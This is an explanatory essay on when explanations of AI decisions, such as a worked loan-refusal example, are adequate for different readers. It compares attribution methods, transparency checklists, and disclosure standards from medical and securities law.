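# When is an explanation of an AI decision good enough? Standards for readers with different levels of expertise

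## Who oversees AI decisions, what they are told and what understanding means

Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a course of treatment. Such a system usually derives its rule from records of past cases, and the rule may combine dozens or hundreds of inputs in ways no person wrote down. An explanation of an AI decision describes why the system produced that result or how the system works in general. Laws in the European Union and the United States entitle some people to such explanations, and the research field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for producing them.

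Whether an explanation is good enough depends on who reads it and what they need to do with it. An overseer is anyone who can check, accept or contest an AI decision: the affected person (the one the decision is about), the staff member who uses the system, an auditor, a regulator or a judge.

### The overseers

A person affected by a decision, such as a refused loan applicant, can accept it, correct her data, contest the outcome, or change something and apply again. She knows her own circumstances best and may be the only one who can see that a debt on file is not hers, but she probably knows nothing about the model. Many applicants will also struggle with plain text and sums, since nearly one in three adults across OECD economies has low literacy or numeracy, according to the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026). The applicant also depends on a firm that gains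 little by helping her. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl argue in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) that companies have an incentive to make explanations useful to the professionals who work with a system, but not to the people it turns down.

Staff such as loan officers, doctors and fraud analysts have to decide whether to follow the system or override it. They know their field and have seen many cases, but rarely know how the model works. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a system that screens about 4.2 million transactions a day for fraud and automatically blocks suspicious ones, though an analyst can override it. About 71% of the transactions it flags are fraudulent, so nearly three in ten are legitimate. To catch those, the analyst needs to see quickly which inputs caused the flag. Regulators and compliance officers need tamper-evident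 logs from which they can reconstruct why a particular payment was blocked. Regulators can hire specialists and demand documents, so length and technical language are much less of a problem for them than for an analyst.

An auditor needs to know about the system as a whole. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hiring system that ranks applicants. April, whom the company rejected, wants to know whether a protected characteristic such as her sex affected her result. Sam, an outside auditor, has to check statistically whether the system's outputs meet a chosen standard of fairness and judge whether they will continue to meet it. April's rejection letter, however clear, is of almost no use for either task.

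Judges rule on whether a decision, or the explanation of it, was lawful. In October 2026, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about credit scores back for rehearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Judges know the law but rely on the parties for the technical facts, which can go badly. Mansi and colleagues cite research on public defenders who found it hard to build a case against forensic software even when they had evaluations of its performance.

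A person's role is a better guide to their task than to their knowledge. A rejected loan applicant may be a statistician, for example, and *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) reports a classification that divides a single role, users, into novices, data experts and AI experts.

### One refusal, explained three ways

Take an invented lender with a very simple system. Every applicant starts at 50 points. The lender adds 1 point per £2,000 of yearly income, up to 30 points, then takes off 25 for each debt collection account (a debt that a creditor has handed to a collection agency) and 0.2 for each percent of her available credit that the applicant is using. It accepts anyone who reaches 50. One applicant earns £40,000, has one collection account and uses 40% of her credit:

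50 + 20 − 25 − 8 = 37

The lender refuses her. What should it tell her?

The lender could send a feature attribution, which shows how much each input raised or lowered the applicant's score. The two main methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME runs the system on cases similar to the real one and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, which is based on game theory, treats the inputs as players in a team and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and the score for a default set of values. If the system only adds and subtracts, this amounts to comparing the applicant with the default one input at a time. The result depends on the default values, which the lender chooses.

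| Input | Applicant | Against a blank file (50 points) | Against a well-off applicant (76 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £40,000 | +20 | −10 |
| Collection accounts | 1 | −25 | −25 |
| Credit in use | 40% | −8 | −4 |
| Total | 37 points | −13 | −39 |

The well-off applicant in the last column earns £60,000, has no collection account and uses 20% of her credit. Both columns are correct, even though income is the rejected applicant's only strength in one and her second-biggest weakness in the other. Either way, she is likely to conclude that earning more would help. Earning more would raise her score but could never get her the loan, because income points stop at 30, which would bring her total to only 47 (50 + 30 − 25 − 8).

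Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) call this problem "reasons without recourse" in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, then listed the four inputs with the highest attribution scores for each refused applicant, much as US lenders do in refusal letters. In 77.3% of the lists made with SHAP and 92.7% of those made with LIME, no input would have reversed the refusal if changed alone. A better way of ranking inputs would fix only part of this, because only 41.0% of the refused applicants could have reversed the decision by changing one input. Another 36.8% had to change two or more together, and 22.2% could not have reversed it at all. The figures vary a good deal between datasets (the SHAP figure was 46.8% on a larger set of loan records), but in none of them could every refused applicant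 have reversed the decision by changing one input.

The lender could instead send a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for another outcome: "Without the debt collection account, we would have accepted you." This is short and true, since she would have scored 62, and it identifies the item most worth checking for a mistake. But if the debt is real and the record can't be removed, she can't act on the explanation. It would be more useful to know that she would score exactly 50 with an income of £60,000 and 25% of her credit in use. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once. Researchers tend to prefer the one closest to the applicant's actual situation, but there is no obvious way to decide whether removing a collection account is a smaller change than adding £20,000 of income.

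Alternatively, the lender could print the full rule. The applicant needs it to find out about the cap on income, or to see that clearing all her credit would still leave her at 45. But she would have to do arithmetic such as 0.2 times 40, and according to the charity National Numeracy, 52% of people in England are at or below a numeracy level at which they may not manage to work out a 10% discount. Printing the rule is also impractical for many real systems, such as the fraud detector above, which combines 250 decision trees and 87 inputs.

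### What a test of understanding can ask

"Understanding" is hard to define as a state of mind, so Speith and colleagues propose to define it through abilities that a researcher can observe, such as predicting what a system will do or judging whether an output is reasonable. A comprehension test likewise checks whether readers understood by giving them questions or tasks with right answers fixed beforehand. The lender's rule can illustrate each main kind.

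| Test | What the reader does | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Repeats a fact from the explanation | How many points did the collection account cost? | 25 |
| Restating | Explains the decision in her own words | Why did the lender refuse you? | The collection account outweighed the points for income |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the decision in a new case | £80,000 income, one collection account, 30% of credit in use | Refusal, at 49 points |
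| Error detection | Tells wrong decisions from right ones | The lender refused someone with £50,000, no collection account and 60% of credit in use | Wrong: 63 points |
| Acting | Chooses a step that serves her purpose | The collection account belongs to a stranger with the same name | Dispute the record |

The forward simulation question is designed to catch readers who missed the cap. Without the cap, the score would be 59 and the lender would accept. Someone who had seen only the attribution could not know about the cap, so a wrong answer can be the fault of the explanation as much as of the reader.

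Researchers also use a related task called counterfactual simulation, but they define it differently. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, the experimenter changes an input and the reader predicts the new result, for example that £70,000 would not have been enough. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the reader has to find a change that reverses the decision, which is closer to what a refused applicant needs.

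Error detection covers more than the table shows. A system can misapply its own rule, apply the rule correctly to false data, or follow a bad rule. An applicant who fully understands the lender's point system can catch a miscalculation, and she can find false data by checking her own records. But she can't judge whether 25 points is a sensible penalty for an old phone bill without figures on how past borrowers repaid. She won't have those figures, though an auditor may.

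*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier and colleagues, 2023) separates comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how" to do or decide something. For example, an applicant may remember every number in her letter and still not know whom to write to. Success on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of success on another. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), people answered three kinds of question about a system that makes recommendations to groups, and their accuracy differed from task to task.

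### Fidelity and self-reported understanding

So far we have assumed that the explanation is true of the system. Fidelity, also called faithfulness or correctness, is how closely an explanation matches what actually drove the system's decision. The lender's full rule has perfect fidelity, because the rule is the system. If the lender had instead decided with a complex model and handed out the points table as a rough guide, the applicant could pass every test on the table and still be wrong about why the lender refused her. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish fidelity, a property of the explanation, from comprehension, a state of the reader. An explanation with perfect fidelity can still describe a wrong decision, such as refusing someone over a stranger's debt.

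An explanation's accuracy can conflict with how easy it is to understand. Phillips and colleagues note that a detailed explanation may match the system closely but be useless to some audiences, while a short one may be easy to follow but leave out much of what the system does.

In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a score that runs from 100 to 999 points and is based on twelve criteria, each with points that consumers can add up themselves. It closely resembles the invented lender's rule. But according to SCHUFA, only around 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores had switched to the new one, with about half expected to do so by the end of 2026. There is also a separate mortgage score, according to Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, who draws on an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. A consumer can therefore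 add up her points correctly and get a score that her bank never looked at.

Self-reported understanding is what readers say about how well they understood, as opposed to what they can show. It is easy to collect, usually with rating scales, but people tend to overrate their understanding. Speith and colleagues cite a classic psychological study in which people overrated their grasp of everyday objects and then failed to explain them. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, such ratings tracked the ability to predict decisions only when the explanations were fully correct. Complaints are self-reports too. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations, quotes people who had seen the new score and said they could not tell which factors had changed their rating or how to improve it. The federation picked out striking cases from its advice centres,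 so they don't show how common the problem is, and nobody tested what these people had understood.

### Four views of an adequate explanation

Lawmakers, courts and researchers have taken four positions on what makes an explanation adequate. The first is that it must contain every item on a required list. The second is that it must give a legally defined reader, such as a reasonable patient or investor, what that reader needs. The third is that real readers must have shown in a test that they understand it. The fourth is that explaining decisions to lay people is the wrong safeguard, and that protection should come from other checks on the system.

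## The view that an adequate explanation covers a required list of contents

A transparency checklist lists the items that an explanation or document must contain. An assessor reads the text and ticks off the items it includes, without having to ask any readers about it.

### The case for checklists

A checklist takes less work to apply than a test with readers. One employee can compare a draft refusal letter with a list, whereas a test requires volunteers, questions and a finished letter. Designers can also use a list before the system exists. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineers' association IEEE that helps designers specify how transparent a planned system should be and assess the transparency of a finished one.

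Firms can also learn from a list what others expect of them, and some evidence suggests that they respond. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of large general-purpose AI models on 100 items. In 2024 the researchers asked developers to submit reports on their practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies published new information on 16.6 items on average, and that every company the researchers had also scored in 2023 published some new information.

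A fixed list should also hold firms to the same standard. A small lender and a large bank have to answer the same questions, and neither can skip one by claiming that its customers don't care.

Lay people can benefit from this information without reading it. April, the rejected job applicant, will never study how a hiring system performed in testing, but Sam, the auditor, can do so for her if the company has recorded the results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises firms to keep an audit trail of whom they gave explanations to and how. *Task 1*, part of the same guidance, adds that the kinds of explanation a firm does not put first for the people affected will probably still be useful for auditing.

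### What the lists contain

The ICO describes six types of explanation in *What goes into an explanation?*. The rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain terms. The responsibility explanation covers who developed and manages the system and whom to contact for a human review. The data explanation covers which data the firm used and where they came from, and the fairness explanation covers what the firm did to avoid bias and whether it treated the person equitably. The safety and performance explanation covers how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is. The impact explanation covers how the decision affects the person and society. Each type has a process part, about how the firm designed and governs the system, and an outcome part, about the particular decision.

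Several of these items are of little use to anyone but an expert, such as the results of formal verification (a mathematical check that a program meets its specification) and the confusion matrix (a table that shows how often the system was right or wrong for each kind of case). The ICO wants firms to add guidance that makes such measures understandable to the people affected, and to translate the workings of the system into everyday language. The list therefore takes the reader into account, but the firm judges its own success, ticking a box in the ICO's *Task 3* for "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable accounts" of the logic. Firms also have some choice about which of the six types to give to whom, so the guidance is looser than a strict checklist.

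NIST's list is much shorter. Phillips and colleagues set out four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its results or its workings.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipient understands the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its result (in other words, it has fidelity).
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. A program that identifies birds, for example, should report that it found no bird when someone shows it an apple.

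Applying all four NIST principles takes more than checking an explanation against a list. The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. Checking accuracy and knowledge limits takes an expert with access to the system. Checking whether an explanation is meaningful requires finding out whether the recipient understood it, which can't be done by reading the document. In 2021, NIST still described the measurement of this as ongoing work.

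In 2020 a group of experts set up by the European Commission completed *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), a voluntary questionnaire for organisations that develop, buy or use AI. It covers seven requirements, including transparency. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) point out in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* that only two of its questions are about explanation. One is whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and the other is whether it continuously surveys users about their understanding of those decisions. The second question takes the reader into account, but such a survey would normally collect self-reported understanding. If the users of a lending system are the loan officers, a lender could also answer yes to both questions without having told applicants anything.

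Winikoff and colleagues propose a more detailed scoresheet, with an entry for how reliable the explanations are and what the developers did to make them reliable. They think an explanation with low fidelity may be worse than none.

The IEEE standard has separate requirements for five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For end users, Winikoff and colleagues summarise the levels roughly as follows:

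| Level | What the end user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | General information on how the system works |
| 2 | The same, in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" questions about particular cases |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" questions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

For safety certifiers, the higher levels may require source code and everything needed to repeat the developer's tests, which would not help a loan applicant. The drafters define transparency as information that is honest and in a form meaningful to the person receiving it. However, the assessor only has to determine whether the property required at each level is "demonstrably present or it is not". IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, which kept the levels for each group.

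The standard covers loan recommendation systems, but none of its five groups is specifically for the person a decision is about. If an assessor counted a refused applicant as a member of the wider public, the lender would mainly have to tell her that she was dealing with a machine and what data it collected.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers models and the companies that build them, not individual decisions. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the items are for specialists. These include the computing power used in training, the main sources of licensed data and whether outsiders can reproduce the safety evaluations. A few could matter to an ordinary user, including the policy on deleting data and whether users know that the company trains its models on their data.

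The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are hard to compare because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added new companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that they also made several items harder to satisfy. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. A voluntary list can therefore get firms to publish more, but they can later stop. For explainability itself, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the standardised data needed to track progress do not exist.

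Independent scoring also takes a lot of work. The 2025 index took the team a year. AI agents helped to find information, but the researchers reviewed each piece by hand. Self-assessment takes far less work but offers less assurance. In *How to complete ALTAI*, the expert group declines to guarantee that a system assessed with its list meets the requirements.

### Whether checklists treat firms alike

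In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026) separately used the same list to assess a product recommender on a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods. Two employees of the platform also used the list to do a joint assessment. For transparency, one researcher's answers scored zero, the other two researchers' answers scored around 3, and the employees' joint answers scored about 4.

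The study covered only one system, and the assessors had little information about it. The platform had bought the recommender ready-made and could not answer several questions about its internals. The online tool had no "don't know" option, so people had to guess. The study therefore can't separate the effect of vague questions from that of missing documents. But many firms buy their AI from someone else and will be in the same position, so a firm's score may depend a good deal on who fills in the form. The researchers still found the list useful for structuring a discussion, though the company found it "very little useful" for evaluating the product.

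The obvious remedy is to make the items more precise, and the people who maintain these lists have done so. After a pilot, the High-Level Expert Group on AI used fewer adjectives that were open to interpretation. The early editions of the transparency index covered whether laypeople could understand a developer's account of risks. In 2025 Wan and colleagues replaced the items on describing risks with one on whether the company discloses the risks it considered.

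Two assessors will probably agree on whether a document lists risks or contains a figure for energy use, but they may well disagree on whether it is clear. Making a list more uniform therefore tends to remove the items about readers, unless the assessor consults readers directly. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, suggests among its criteria that the explanation accurately reflects the system, errors included, and that a significant proportion of the people consulted confirmed it was clear and comprehensible. The second criterion relies on readers' own reports and does not test whether they understood.

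### A refusal letter with every item on the list

The invented lender from the previous section could write a letter that covers all six of the ICO's types of explanation and contains only true sentences.

| Type | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Rationale | You scored 37 points and needed 50. Compared with our reference customer, you lost 10 points on income, 25 for a debt collection account and 4 for credit in use. A higher income earns more points. |
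| Responsibility | Our credit team runs the system. Write to the address below if you want a person to review the decision. |
| Data | We used the income you stated and your file from a credit bureau. |
| Fairness | The system does not use your sex or ethnic origin. In our tests it approved men and women at similar rates. |
| Safety and performance | In testing, the system was right about 90% of past borrowers. |
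| Impact | This refusal will not appear on your credit file. We often accept people who apply again after their income has risen. |

The applicant would reasonably conclude that she should earn more and try again, but income points are capped, so no pay rise could get her the loan. The lender accepts many people whose income has risen, but not people who have a collection account and are using 40% of their credit.

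The accuracy figure is no better. If 90% of past borrowers repaid their loans, a system that approved everybody would also have been right about 90% of them. An auditor would ask for the confusion matrix and see the problem, but the applicant has no reason to ask for it.

The letter does tell her about the collection account and where to write, so she can dispute the debt if it is someone else's. Some of the other lists would serve her better than the ICO's. Level 4 of the IEEE standard would let her ask what would happen if she earned £80,000, and she would learn that she would still be refused, though she would have to think of the question. The IEEE standard also excludes deceptive information, which might rule out the letter altogether. But to apply that rule, an assessor has to judge what a reader will conclude from a set of true sentences, and a checklist was supposed to make such judgements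 about readers unnecessary.

A defender of checklists could add an item requiring the lender to state any limit on how far an input can help. That would fix this letter, but another lender might count income only after two years in the same job, and its letter would need a different item. The people who write a general list can't foresee every such rule.

### What fixed headings do for readers

The best evidence on how a mandatory list works for readers comes from the leaflets in medicine packs. In the European Union, these leaflets follow a template that prescribes the headings and their order. Manufacturers have to test their finished leaflets on readers, but nobody had tested the template itself until Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015) compared it with a revised one in *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*.

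They recruited 64 British and 64 Dutch volunteers and used a real leaflet for the drug carbamazepine, under an invented name. Each person worked with both templates. One had readable text under the headings and the other had gibberish, so that only the headings could help. The interviewer read out questions such as whether someone with heart problems may take the medicine, and the volunteer pointed to the heading where the answer should be. The researchers started with 25 questions and dropped four because of misleading wording. These are the average numbers of correct locations out of the remaining 21:

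| | EU template | Revised template |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | 15.69 | 17.27 |
| Headings only | 15.06 | 15.86 |

With readable text, people using the official template went to the wrong place for about a quarter of the questions. The revised template reduced mistakes from 5.3 to 3.7. With headings alone, the difference was small and barely statistically significant. These results call for some caution because the researchers were testing their own design, though they also reported where it did worse.

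Extra subheadings mostly helped. Far more people found the information on check-ups when it had its own subheading, "Tests". But when the instructions were divided into how, how much, when and how long to take the medicine, about 15% of people looking for the time of day went to the wrong part. Some people who wanted to know about stopping the medicine looked in a new section on possible problems, but that information was elsewhere. People who were lost tried headings such as "Contents of the pack and other information" and usually didn't find what they wanted there.

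When participants saw both versions side by side, 68% of those with a strong preference chose the revised template and 32% chose the official one. Their separate ratings of each leaflet, including for how easy it was to find things, did not differ, so a regulator who relied on those ratings would have missed the improvement.

The study measured whether people could find information but did not require them to answer the questions, so some may have found the right paragraph and misunderstood it. A refusal letter is much shorter than a medicine leaflet, so finding things in it should be easier. Even so, the ICO's headings could cause similar trouble if a lender copied them into its letters. An applicant who wants to report a stranger's debt might look under data, fairness or responsibility.

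### What happens when an item is missing

Defenders of checklists can fairly reply that readers can't understand information they aren't given. If the lender leaves out the address for requesting a review, an applicant who understands her score still can't contest it. If it leaves out the cap on income, she won't learn about the cap from the explanation, however plainly it is written.

Experts have the same problem. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with the questions used to evaluate their models. Without that information, even an expert auditor can't tell how much of a good result comes from a model having seen the answers. The Norwegian platform's staff couldn't explain their recommender partly because they didn't have the supplier's documentation, and a comprehension test would not have given them it.

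This is a strong argument for requiring certain contents, but it doesn't show that those contents are enough. The misleading refusal letter had every type of explanation on the list, and readers of the same medicine information did better when the headings changed. But a regulator who preferred to test readers would still need something like a list, if only to decide which facts to test.

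## The view that the reader sets the standard: disclosure law in medicine and investment

Judges had to decide how much explanation is enough long before lenders used AI. Patients have sued doctors for not warning them of a risk, and shareholders have sued companies for leaving facts out of their documents. Courts have mostly decided such cases by asking what a particular reader, such as a reasonable patient or a reasonable investor, would have wanted to know, rather than by listing what a disclosure must contain. The outcome then depends heavily on which reader they choose. These cases don't bind lenders, who answer to credit and data protection statutes, but they show how a standard based on the reader works in practice.

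### What doctors usually say

Under the professional standard, which takes no account of the patient, a doctor has said enough if a responsible body of other doctors would have said no more. British courts call this the Bolam test, after a 1957 case. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, largely applied it to warnings about risk in *Sidaway*. Lord Diplock, who went furthest, accepted that a judge, as "a highly educated man of experience", would want to know all the risks of an operation, and thought the doctor would tell him if he asked. But he saw no duty to volunteer risks to any patient, because he thought the only effect of a warning could be to put patients off treatment they needed.

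A court can apply this standard by hearing evidence from doctors, and a doctor can comply by doing what colleagues do. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped applying it to warnings about risk. The judges objected that it excused differences between doctors that had nothing to do with medical science, since some doctors thought patients were owed less information. An equivalent rule for lenders would make a vague refusal letter adequate as long as enough reputable lenders sent vague letters.

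### The reasonable patient

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had rejected the professional standard much earlier, in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk-typist with pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended spinal surgery but did not tell him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. He was still on crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that mentioning so small a risk was bad practice because it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed.

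The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial and doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose. A doctor who testified to one might only be describing what he would do himself, and a habit of saying nothing could be mistaken for a professional rule. The court instead required a doctor to disclose a risk if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably give the risk weight in deciding whether to have the treatment.

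The judges decided not to ask what Canterbury himself would have found important. A doctor can't read a patient's mind, and a patient injured by a risk will naturally say he would have wanted to hear about it. For the same reason, they asked what a prudent person would have decided if properly warned, and treated Canterbury's own testimony on this as relevant but not decisive.

The patient-based standard also changed what patients had to prove. Under the professional standard, they had to find a doctor willing to testify that colleagues would have given the warning. After *Canterbury*, they still needed medical experts to establish how large a risk was, but not to show that it would have mattered to a patient. LSU Law's *Reasonable-Person Standard* explains that jurors could use common sense to judge that, based on what they would have wanted to be told. Some US states nevertheless kept the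 professional standard.

### The particular patient

Nadine Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology and had worked for a drug company, and her mother and sister were doctors. In 1999 she was expecting her first baby. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger. Women with diabetes had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this. The risk of serious harm to the baby was much smaller, at about 1 in 500 for an injury to the nerves of the arm and under 1 in 1,000 for cerebral palsy or death. McLellan believed that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. He went without enough oxygen for up to 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy.

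Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The Scottish courts held that this general concern was not enough because she had not asked about specific risks. The UK Supreme Court called that a reversal of logic, since patients who know less are less able to ask the right question and have more need of the answer. Even Montgomery, who was well educated, had not asked the question that would have prompted the warning. Similarly, a refused applicant can't ask about a cap on income points if she has never heard of it.

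In *Montgomery* the judges adopted the reasonable patient standard and added a further duty from an Australian case. A risk also counts as material if the doctor knows, or reasonably should know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. In the Australian case, a woman who was already blind in one eye had an operation that carried a risk of blindness in the other. Most people would fear losing an eye, but she would be left completely blind. She had also asked anxiously about the risks.

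Montgomery could probably have won without the added duty. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Lady Hale wrote that any reasonable mother would have wanted to take these risks into account. The added duty matters when someone's circumstances are unusual and the person explaining knows about them.

The court also said that a doctor's advice works only if the patient can understand it. "Bombarding" her with technical information that she can't reasonably be expected to grasp therefore does not fulfil the duty, and neither does getting her signature on a form. The duty is still one of reasonable care, so a doctor who explained a risk sensibly would probably not be liable merely because the patient had misunderstood. The judges in *Canterbury* had said explicitly that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort has done his duty even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, "may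 not fully grasp it".

### Who decides which options to mention

*Montgomery* also requires doctors to tell patients about "reasonable alternative" treatments. *Back to the future*, a law article, points out that it did not settle who decides what is reasonable, which left patients and doctors uncertain. The UK Supreme Court settled the question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch had gone into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not prescribe or mention anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after going home. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of doctors agreed with her.

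The family lost. The judges held that narrowing down the possible treatments is a matter of medical skill, so the professional standard applies. In their example, a diagnosis has ten possible treatments, and the doctor, supported by a responsible body of colleagues, considers four reasonable. She must tell the patient about all four, including their risks and advantages, but need not mention the other six, even if she knows that other responsible doctors would offer them. The judges feared that any wider duty would overload patients, leave doctors guessing what a court might later think, and encourage doctors to list every conceivable treatment to protect themselves.

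*Disappointingly clinical*, a law article on the ruling, calls it inconsistent with *Montgomery* and warns that it could undo much of the progress made there. In Guildhall Chambers' *Back to the drawing board for patient autonomy* (2023), barristers doubt that the ruling means a return to paternalism, partly because a court can still reject a doctor's view that does not withstand logical analysis. The critics seem right about a patient who would have chosen one of the six options she wasn't told about because, like Montgomery herself, she can't ask about something she has never heard of. But the judges were right that ten options, most of them poor, may help a patient less than four good ones.

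The invented lender's refusal shows how much the choice of reader matters. The applicant scored 37 points and needed 50. Because of the cap, she could not have reached 50 by earning more. Suppose she has also told the lender that she starts a £60,000 job next month.

| Standard | What the lender would have to tell her |
|---|---|
| Professional | Whatever reputable lenders usually say, perhaps only "your credit history" |
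| Reasonable applicant | The collection account and the cap, since many people would otherwise try to earn more and apply again |
| Particular applicant | The same, and that even in the new job she will score only 47 unless she also uses less of her credit |

If a court followed *McCulloch*, lenders would decide which ways of reaching 50 points were realistic enough to mention. The lender could then choose not to tell the applicant that she would get the loan in her new job if she cut her credit use to 25%, provided that enough reputable lenders would also have left this out.

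### The reasonable investor

Company law uses a similar imagined reader. In the US Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc., et al. v. Northway, Inc* (1976), National had bought 34% of TSC from its founder's family and placed five people on TSC's board. The board proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a document recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document left out both facts about how far National controlled TSC and unfavourable information about the deal from an investment bank.

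The lower court had ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The US Supreme Court thought this standard too low and required a substantial likelihood that such a shareholder "would" give the fact weight when voting. Northway did not have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. According to LexPlug's case summary, *TSC Indus., Inc. v. Northway, Inc*, the omitted fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court found none of the omissions so obviously material that it could rule against the companies without a trial.

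The change from "might" to "would" makes documents shorter because the reasonable investor standard gives a firm a reason to leave things out. Under the "might" standard, managers who feared being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", since almost any fact might interest someone. A transparency checklist can have the same effect if people keep adding items and never remove any.

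### Investors who need less and clients who need more

US law also lets companies tell some investors less. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that a company could skip the usual registration and disclosure only when it offered shares to people able to fend for themselves. Ralston Purina, the company in that case, had offered shares to employees who included stenographers and a bakeshop foreman, and it had not shown that they could get the information registration would have given them. In 1982 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set a simpler rule. A company selling privately to "accredited investors" did not have to give them any particular information, although it still could not defraud them. A person could qualify with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million.

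Wealth is easy to check but a poor measure of understanding. A finance lecturer on an ordinary salary did not qualify as an accredited investor, even though someone who had just inherited a million dollars did. In 2020 the SEC also began accepting certain professional licences, which at least require an exam. A lender would make the same kind of mistake if it gave poorer applicants fuller explanations, since some of them will be statisticians.

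The SEC's *In the Matter of Arleen W. Hughes* (1948) had taken the opposite approach. Hughes, an investment adviser in Colorado Springs, sold her clients securities that she owned herself, without fully disclosing what she had paid or the best price on the open market. The SEC revoked her registration and ruled that the explanation an adviser owes depends on the client, so someone unfamiliar with the securities business needs a fuller one than an informed investor. The client must also actually understand, before each sale is complete, that the adviser is selling her own securities. This requirement goes beyond *Canterbury* and *Montgomery*, which require only reasonable care.

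In *Hughes v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, decided in 1949, Hughes lost even though every client had signed an agreement with her. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Hughes v. SEC*, most of them told the appeals court that they fully understood her double role as adviser and seller. They may well have understood it, but this understanding was self-reported, and it could not cover prices that she had never told them. No comprehension test was needed to show that, but one would have been more useful if she had disclosed the prices in a dense document and the clients had said they understood it.

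The *Hughes* rule is strict partly because the Commission treated Hughes as a fiduciary, someone legally required to put the client's interests before her own. An ordinary lender deciding on a loan application usually has no such duty.

### The case for an imagined reader

If the standard is an imagined reader, a firm can write its explanation in advance. A lender can ask what a reasonable applicant would want to know, draft one letter, and send it to everyone it refuses for similar reasons. Neither the lender nor a judge who later reviews the letter has to test it on volunteers.

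Judges can also consider circumstances that a list would miss. In *Montgomery* the UK Supreme Court refused to reduce materiality to percentages, because the importance of a risk also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much she wants the benefit and what else she could choose. The misleading refusal letter contained every item on the ICO's list, but a judge who asked what a reasonable applicant needs would probably see quickly that it should have mentioned the cap.

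There is also a principled reason to prefer an imagined reader to real ones. A survey can show what people notice and understand, but lawmakers may want to give them more than they expect. Even if most borrowers never read past the first paragraph, a lender isn't entitled to hide the interest rate in the second.

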